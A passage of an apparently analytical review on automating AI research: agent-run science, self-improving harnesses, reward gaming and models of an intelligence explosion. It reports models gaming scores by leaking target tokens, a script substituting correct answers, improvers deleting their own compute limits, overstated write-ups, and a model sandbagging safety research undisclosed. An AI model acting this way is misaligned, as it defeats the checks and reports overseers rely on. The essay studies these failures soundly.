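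It also made poor use of criticism. Its own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, when it needed to redesign the experiments. Lack of money did not hold it back, since both projects ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. These limitations don't seem serious enough to discount scores this low, and when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, nearly all the same faults appeared. The models tested are no longer the newest, though, and stronger models may have better judgement.

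The agent did not hide or misrepresent its results in any significant way, unlike the models in InnovationEval. One possible reason is that a paper can report a negative result, whereas a model told to beat a score has no useful result to report if its method fails.

### A community of agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment that produced 936 studies (summarised in Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). For twelve weeks, agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms and reviewed each other's work. People chose the topics and paid for the computing, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

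The agents were good at checking. An agent editing a journal that the agents had founded read the code of three submissions and found a mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Other agents turned 276 criticisms from reviewers into programs and ran them on the data. These tests overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. Reviewers that read only the text did worse. They often repeated an objection after the author had corrected the paper, because the author had openly mentioned the limitation in the new version.

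The agents were weaker at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated that result as proof that no effect existed. Agents also once plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

How original the agents' studies were depends on what they are compared with. The preprint compares 125 agent studies with 166 human papers on continual learning, which concerns how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agent studies. The human papers also more often proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one (76% compared with 11%).

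These gaps exaggerate the difference, because leading conferences had accepted all the human papers, partly for their novelty, while nobody had selected the agent studies in that way. Another comparison used 202 human preprints from the same months, whether or not a conference had accepted them. The agents trailed these preprints by only 0.39 points out of 10 on novelty and led by about two points on rigour. But the judges were two Gemini models reading only the text, the kind of review that misled Zhang and colleagues. The agents are probably less original than human researchers, but by a smaller margin than 20% against 90%.

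### Judgement with a known score

The strongest evidence in the agents' favour comes from a test of how well they choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates this skill from programming. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks come from AI development and include selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one GPU.

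Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked through the same coding agent. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed for a given score / GPU-hours the model needed for the same score.

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were few tasks and the results varied greatly between them. Even so, when the goal is clear, the best model now chooses and interprets experiments more efficiently than specialists do. Opus 5.5's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay.

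A model can reach an expert's score sooner without going far beyond it. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

The study also tested how much a known score matters. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data and kept the rest the same. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had not faced the harder version, so the lower figures don't show that people would have done better than the models. Still, this test is better evidence that a clear score matters than a comparison of *FrontierCS 2* with InnovationEval, which differ in many other ways.

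Models were also worse than people at recognising lucky results. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

A language model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined known parts, and a few changed one of those parts. None contained a part that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. The experts' submissions contained no new parts either, though 72% combined known parts and 8% changed one. The tasks evidently reward good combinations, at least within 40 hours, so the results don't establish whether models are less inventive than people.

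### Choosing what to study

Unlike *TasteVal*, which gives agents a problem, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let them choose their own. Six models each received seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026 and proposed small experiments inspired by them, five at a time. They also ranked their proposals and predicted the outcomes. Separate agents then ran the experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones.

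Of 415 proposals, AI reviewers judged 194 (47%) to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Most proposals extended the paper, about a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. The agents also tended to have the same ideas. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same check first, whether working alone or in teams. Proposing and running five experiments with a single agent cost about $15, so the approach could be useful even if only a modest share of the experiments are good.

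The agents were less good at picking their best proposals. The proposal they chose as best was the reviewers' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the proposal they had written first worked about as well. Language models made all these judgements, and some of those models were also being tested. Human researchers might have valued different experiments.

Kanke found that the agents usually wrote down obvious ideas first, then ranked their ideas in roughly the order they had written them. The study ran every experiment, so the ranking had no effect. An agent that could run only one experiment from each list would often choose the most predictable one.

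## How results could be fed back into the model

In the last step of the proposal, the results of an AI system's research improve the next system. They can do so in four ways:

| What the research produces | How it is used | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, code and records of experiments | Developers train a model on them | The model's parameters |
| Scores from experiments | Reinforcement learning shifts the model towards ideas that scored well | The model's parameters |
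| Better training methods, faster code or better chips | Developers build the next model with them | The next model, or the cost of training it |
| Better tools and instructions for the agent itself | The agent works with them from then on | The harness, while the model stays the same |

All four have worked at least partly. The gains in training speed are real but mostly modest, and some of the largest jumps in score came from rewriting the harness around an unchanged model. In each case, people still chose the goal and built the test that measured progress.

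### Papers and code as training data

A model has little to learn from its own unselected writing, as Trazzi and a commenter agreed in 2021. Training on an unlimited amount of this text would not change the model, because its current probabilities already give the lowest average penalty on text generated from them.

A model trained on a limited amount of its own output gets worse. Suppose it uses an uncommon technique in one program out of 1,000. A training set of 1,000 of its programs has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no example of that technique, in which case the next model becomes less likely to use it. Over several rounds the rare techniques disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Adding human-written text in every round limits the damage because it reintroduces the rare techniques.

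Generated data helps when something outside the model selects it. For code, that can be a test. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests pass all of those and 5% of the faulty ones. The share of correct programs among those that pass is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 90%.

Running the programs shows which attempts work, which the model could not determine on its own. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) cites an early example called STaR, in which a model wrote out its reasoning on problems with known answers. The developers discarded reasoning that led to a wrong answer and trained the model on the rest, which taught it to solve harder problems.

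A drawback of filtering is that problems the model never solves contribute no examples, so the training set drifts towards what the model can already do.

Running the code is a weaker filter for whole research papers. A rerun can catch numbers that don't match the code, as in many of the ResearchArena papers, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from correct numbers, such as treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The evidence for this kind of training comes mainly from short problems with known answers. The closest example from research is the filtered records of agents' attempts in *ML-AutoResearch*, where people still had to decide what counted as good work.

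### Experimental results as a reward

A model can learn from how well its ideas score, instead of training on the text of its research. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, by a team at Stanford University, tests this most directly. One model, the ideator, proposes ideas in plain English. Another model, or the same one in a different role, turns each idea into changes to an existing program. It writes ten versions at once, tries up to twice to repair any that don't fit the existing code, and submits the first that does. A scheduler then finds free GPUs, runs the experiment and returns the score. With the two Claude 4.5 models, about 90% or more of the ideas for one of the tasks ran and gave a valid result.

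That task concerned pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The other task concerned post-training, which adapts a pre-trained model to particular uses. The ideator had to improve on GRPO, the method used to train Faraday, for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

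The team first tried evolutionary search. In every round, the ideator saw earlier ideas and their scores. Some prompts asked it to combine the strengths of ideas that had beaten the starting method, and others asked for something completely different. The two kinds were equally common at first, and the share of combinations then grew. These are the best results after ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas:

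| Task | Starting method | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training, time to reach the set loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The post-training result is best treated as a tie with the human one, which came from a student on a Stanford course. The gap is only 0.6 points, and 69.4% was the highest of about 500 scores on the same validation problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached that score in the second round by removing two parts of GRPO, including the limits on how far one update can change the model, and then tuning the settings. It did not improve on that score afterwards.

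On pre-training, the human record was about nine times as fast as the search's best result. That record combines the work of many people over more than a year, so a ten-round search was unlikely to match it. More worryingly, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving with more rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

Three rounds of 80 ideas from GPT-5, with feedback between rounds, produced a clearly better result than 240 ideas generated without feedback. Some ideas closely resembled methods from papers published in the previous three months, so the models were doing more than adjusting settings.

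However, evolutionary search doesn't change the ideator, because the lessons are in the prompt and a new search starts without them. To change the model itself, the team trained Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, with the scores as rewards. Each training step compared 128 pre-training ideas or 256 post-training ideas, and running the 128 pre-training ideas at once took 1,024 GPUs.

The average score rose on both tasks, from 0.253 to 0.343 on post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 on pre-training, where the score was 1 divided by the loss. But the best score in each batch did not rise. The model had learned to repeat itself, and versions of two simple changes went from 51 of its 128 pre-training ideas at the start to 119 by the end. It also reasoned for less time before answering, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning were more likely to crash.

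Much of the rise in the average may come from fewer crashes, since a failed experiment scored zero. The starting method for pre-training scores about 0.307. If every working idea had only matched that score, the average would still have risen from 0.194 to 0.246 as the share of working ideas went from 63% to 80%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors ideas that score well on average, but research needs one excellent idea more than many acceptable ones. Suppose a safe idea always gives 50% accuracy, while a risky idea gives 65% one time in five and otherwise crashes, scoring zero. Risky ideas average only 13%, so training makes the model propose such ideas less often. Yet a researcher who tried ten of them would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of reaching 65% at least once. The team tried a few remedies, such as a penalty for similar ideas, and stopped when they saw no clear early gains.

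This conflict was weaker in Faraday's training, because the task was to reproduce a known figure and the developers wanted reliable attempts. The method that improved Faraday may therefore not work for inventing things. The Stanford team also supplied both problems, the starting code, the data and the scoring. They did not test whether the best ideas work on larger models or other data.

### New methods for the next model

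Developers can also use a discovery to build the next model, even if no model learns from it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent whose discoveries have already been used this way. The agent uses two Gemini models to write programs, a faster one for a wide range of ideas and a stronger one for better suggestions. Automatic tests score each program, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which earlier programs to show the models in the next round.

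AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it had helped speed up the training of its own successor. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

The 23% speedup saved only 1% overall because it applied to a small part of training. Doing 1.23 times as much work per second reduces the time for that calculation by about 19%. If this saved 1% overall, the calculation took up only about 5% of training, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. Making training cheaper also does not make the model more capable, although the company can spend the savings on more training.

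A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, work that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

These are a vendor's success stories, and the size of a gain depends heavily on how well people had already tuned the code. *KernelShift* (2026) measured this with kernels, the small routines that do most of the arithmetic in AI software. The best agents sped up kernels from three general-purpose libraries to between 1.6 and 2.7 times their original speed. On six kernels that a vendor had specially tuned, the best agent reached only 0.70 times the vendor's speed on average. A leading AI company's training code is probably more like the tuned kernels.

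Agents also need considerable work from people. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a kernel-writing project in which people set the objective, the constraints and the rules for accepting a result. When progress stalled, they switched to another family of models or had agents debate the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

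Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built a much simpler version called autoresearch. An agent is allowed to edit one file, the code that trains a small language model. It makes a change, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the loss on unseen text has fallen. VentureBeat reports that one overnight run of 126 experiments lowered that loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a longer run, the agent did about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 improvements. Together, they cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

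Just before the agent's run, two people had cut the time on the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* repository from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%, by switching to a different training dataset. Choosing data was outside the agent's task, so this doesn't show that the agent would have missed the idea. But how much an agent improves the result can depend heavily on which part of the problem people give it.

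*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) notes that autoresearch is not quite self-improvement, because the agent tunes a different and much smaller model than the one it runs on. Critics also said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, since his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. He is right that his agent can make a wider range of changes, but the critics have a point about the structure, because both methods need a number that a computer can measure quickly.

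Falck and colleagues similarly object that discoveries made by trying to raise a benchmark score tend not to be useful elsewhere. The 20 improvements are a partial counterexample because they worked on a larger model, but that model was still small and used the same code.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows where improvements in training come from over a longer period. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, in 77 records. METR (2026) classified each record with help from Claude Code. Four of the records are credited jointly to an AI system and a person. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, though it found them similar to recent human records. One of the AI systems found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

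METR also traced where the ideas came from and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted techniques a further 3.0-fold, and ideas invented during the contest 1.6-fold. Most of the progress therefore came from using existing work. This strengthens the case for the proposal's second step, since an agent that could reliably implement papers might improve training a good deal without inventing anything. However, the supply of ready-made ideas can shrink. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

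Small-scale findings sometimes carry over to large models. Muon, a method for updating a network's parameters that came out of the speedrun, later helped train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR warns that other tricks may work only at small scale, and the speedrun's records don't show how many ideas failed.

### Rewriting the harness

An AI system can also improve the program around its model, which is far cheaper than training a new one. Zelikman and colleagues showed this in 2023 with STOP. They started with a short program, the improver *I*, which asks a language model *L* for better versions of a solution *s* and returns the one with the highest score *u*. The quality of an improver is its average result over a set of tasks *D*:

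*û*(*I*) = (1 / |*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)).

Since the improver is itself a program with a score, it can work on its own code:

*I*_t = *I*_(t−1)(*û*, *I*_(t−1), *L*).

With GPT-4, the improver got better on average over one to three rounds of rewriting itself, on a puzzle that involved finding a hidden pattern in noisy strings of bits. GPT-4 rewrote it to use known search strategies, such as keeping several good solutions and combining them. Without further changes, one of the better improvers beat the original on five other tasks by 1.5 to 54 percentage points. With the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the improver got worse when it rewrote itself. This kind of loop evidently needs a model that can already recognise and write better code.

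*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change on a coding benchmark.

The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have missed the best agent.

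After 80 rounds with the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had added to itself more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and picking the best.

When the original agent made all the changes, instead of each agent changing itself, progress soon slowed. So the improved agents were better at improving agents, which a self-improving loop requires. The improvements also helped a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the harness designed with its predecessor, compared with 19.0% in the original harness.

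The starting agent was deliberately basic, however, and part of the gain came from adding features that human-designed agents already had. The final agent performed about as well as the best open agent on SWE-bench and worse than the best closed ones. The improvements also transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent developed on SWE-bench did twice as well as the original on Polyglot, but the one developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the original.

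People wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the system could not change them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems without this restriction, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by estimating how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be. All of these systems are still limited by their underlying model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggested letting the system rewrite its model's training code as well, but left that for later because training is so expensive.

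### How errors compound

A loop builds new findings on old ones, so even a small error rate can make later findings unreliable. If a new training method depends on ten findings, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

Now add a check that catches 80% of wrong findings and never rejects a right one. Out of 100 findings, 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and the check lets 2 of the wrong ones through. The share of right findings among those that pass is 90/92 ≈ 97.8%, and the chance that ten of them are all right is 0.978¹⁰ ≈ 80%. The same check achieves much less if the findings are worse to begin with:

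| Findings that are right before the check | Findings that are right after it | All ten right, without the check | All ten right, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.8% | 35% | 80% |
| 70% | 92.1% | 3% | 44% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 0.1% | 16% |

These figures assume that the findings are right or wrong independently, and that the check is equally likely to catch each error. In practice, errors often have a common cause, such as a bug in the evaluation code. That makes it more likely that all ten findings are right, but also more likely that many are wrong together. If the check runs the same faulty code, it will miss all the errors the bug causes. A reimplementation would probably not share the bug, so it could be a useful check inside the loop.

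Keeping every change that raises a score also means keeping some useless changes that raised it by chance. If 2% of useless changes looked like improvements, 700 experiments would produce about 14 false improvements. Karpathy's test on a larger model suggests that the 20 changes helped as a set, since an 11% gain is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show which of them contributed.

How far an error spreads also depends on how the result is used. Developers test a training method again each time they train a model with it, and a useless change wastes some time but rarely does lasting harm. Training a model on a false claim doesn't test whether the claim is true, and developers may find it hard to trace later mistakes back to it.

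### Rewards that can be gamed

Optimising a score favours changes that exploit its flaws, so the resulting errors push the score in one direction, unlike chance errors. While the Stanford team was developing its pre-training task, ideas from the models several times gave the network access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. This lowered the loss, but the network learned nothing useful. The team fixed the evaluation settings and made the final test reveal one token at a time. It also put the scoring code for the mathematics task in a file that the system could not edit.

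Zelikman and colleagues had a similar problem with STOP. They first wrote the limits on computing into the improver's instructions, but later versions of the improver deleted them. They fixed this by moving the limits into the scoring function, which was outside the code the system was rewriting.

Both teams noticed because the cheating was crude and the programs were short. A problem would be harder to notice if the score were accurate but incomplete. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety or robustness, a self-improving agent could become less safe and robust over many generations while its score rises. They kept their agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change and found no harmful behaviour.

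Written reports cannot replace a sound score, as the overstated write-ups in InnovationEval showed. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. An ordinary score might not reveal this, because it doesn't measure how well the model could have done.

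## Whether such a loop would speed up or stall

An agent that can implement papers speeds up one part of a research project, and the other parts limit how much this helps. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a project and an agent does it ten times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before and the coding shrinks to 4%, so the project takes 64% of the original time, which makes it 1.56 times as fast. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

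1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

If coding takes 40% of the time, making it instant would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67, because the other 60% would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case of it, in which human code review became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more and more of the company's code.

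The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work, but they also take on jobs that used to be too slow to bother with. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes add to what the company gets done, but nobody had thought them worth four years of a person's time.

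In either case the speedup happens only once. A project that runs 1.67 times as fast still runs at a constant speed, but a self-improving loop accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists have a standard model of how research effort turns into progress, and several groups have applied it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it can do on given hardware, and let *R* be research input, such as the number of researchers. The growth rate of *A* is

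*c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to

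*A*^λ · *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ − β),

which increases only if λ is larger than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Here are two cases with β = 0.5, in which the first doubling takes six months:

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months |

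When λ is 0.6, each doubling takes less time than the last, and any number of them would fit into about seven and a half years. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so growth would have to slow at some point, but the model doesn't predict when.

Researchers can also estimate the ratio *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. When both grow steadily, *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. If research input and efficiency both triple every year, *r* is 1.

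### Estimates of *r*

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that *r* may well be high enough for a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone. They estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and that it might double every few days or faster soon after AI had fully automated AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes both figures in *AI-driven software explosion; robot hands are still bad; better LLMs via pdb*.

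In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of packing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of packing in more than ten.

Other estimates of *r* come from Epoch AI, for which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* in 2025, and from work on computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected these and added a new one:

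| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

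Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. The margin can be small. Tadepalli's figure is the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in staff at leading AI companies (about 2.4-fold), which gives 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

Tadepalli also objects to the simple model because it assumes that enough weak researchers can match any strong one. If so, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency determines how many AI researchers the hardware can run, and capability determines what share of research tasks they can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest.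 If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

In this model, an explosion requires the returns for both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. Tadepalli puts them at 3.45 and 1.07. Both figures are uncertain, so he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges, and 49% of the draws led to an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability. The simulation is more useful for showing how heavily the outcome depends on one input, the speed at which AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the lowest speeds and in 85% of the fifth with the highest. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

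### Whether experiments run out of compute

None of this accounts for the computing power that experiments need. A company with fixed hardware can get more thinking from its AI researchers by improving their software, but a shortage of GPUs may still delay their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far extra thinking can replace missing compute.

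Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. Researchers who are short of compute can design experiments more carefully, pick the most promising ones and run them at a smaller scale, and with enough such effort research keeps growing. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and compute sets a ceiling. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, for example, research input is

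1 / (0.5 / compute + 0.5 / labour).

Starting from one unit of each, this equals 1. A million units of labour with the same compute would raise it only to 2.

The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still *r* > 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research input counts, so *r* times that share has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

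Ho and Whitfill worked through the middle case, giving compute about two thirds of the weight and labour the remaining third. This divides the effective return by about three, which brings it below 1. The same reduction lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The companies had greatly increased their compute per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58, well into the range where compute and researchers are substitutes. But the leading models had also grown, so a useful experiment may need more compute than it used to. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative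 values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same data support opposite conclusions, and the more pessimistic one has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, an estimate they acknowledge could be badly wrong. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments, the quantity they wanted to study, the same for every company in every year. The two models split the same way in every variation they tried, but none of those variations can make up for the missing data.

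Another reply to the compute objection is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Because both inputs grow together, the condition for the loop to speed up is again *r* > 1, even if they are complements.

That reply works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed difficulty, but it fails if they have to test ideas on models close to the best ones. The same efficiency gains go into making those models more capable, so the hardware can still fit only as many runs as before. Evidence from earlier tests is mixed. Muon carried over from a small speed contest to large models, but other tricks from that contest may work only at small scale. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with less than half their GPU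 time, so better judgement can replace some compute, at least on small tasks.

### Gains that came from scale and data

Estimates of *r* assume that past efficiency gains would continue on fixed hardware, but many of those gains may have depended on hardware growth. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, changes that help more at larger scale accounted for a factor of 2,700. The rest improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year. Using that growth rate in the numerator would lower Tadepalli's *r* from 1.07 to about 0.1.

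This is an extreme reading, since an innovation that works best at large scale still helps at today's scale, which is already enormous. But it is a stronger objection than the compute bottleneck in one respect, because it could apply even if AI researchers could run all the experiments they need. If the benefit of new methods grows with the hardware, their discoveries could still help less than past ones did.

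Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises a related doubt, that most software progress may have come from better data rather than new algorithms. A model can't speed up that kind of progress by thinking about algorithms, but it could help produce the data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that filtering text from the web was a one-time gain, but AI systems could help design new environments for reinforcement learning. The practice tasks that Falck and colleagues made from published papers, mostly with the help of a language model, are an early example.

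### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both companies publish figures on how much of their research AI now does, and most of these measure activity. Anthropic, for example, reports the share of its code that Claude writes and an eightfold rise in code per engineer. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, although the company had much more compute by then.

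OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, it also reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than these measures do.

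Anthropic's evidence on the quality of research decisions is also mixed. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore much more useful for catching mistakes than for improving on a researcher who is doing well.

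In another project, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

The closest thing to a measure of progress is a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both the number and what it would imply. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the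 uplift it observed. Redwood's author guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough.

Under Amdahl's law, a small disagreement about the share of research time taken up by people's work can produce such different answers. If making people five times as fast doubles the overall pace, that share must be 62.5%. If doubling the pace requires making them forty times as fast, the share is 51%. Nobody has measured the share precisely enough to distinguish between these two figures.

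### Whether the present loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues used the poll to test whether AI progress is already feeding on itself. Their model does not wait for AI to take over all research. It asks how much one step in capability adds to research, and whether that is enough to bring the next step sooner. Progress accelerates if

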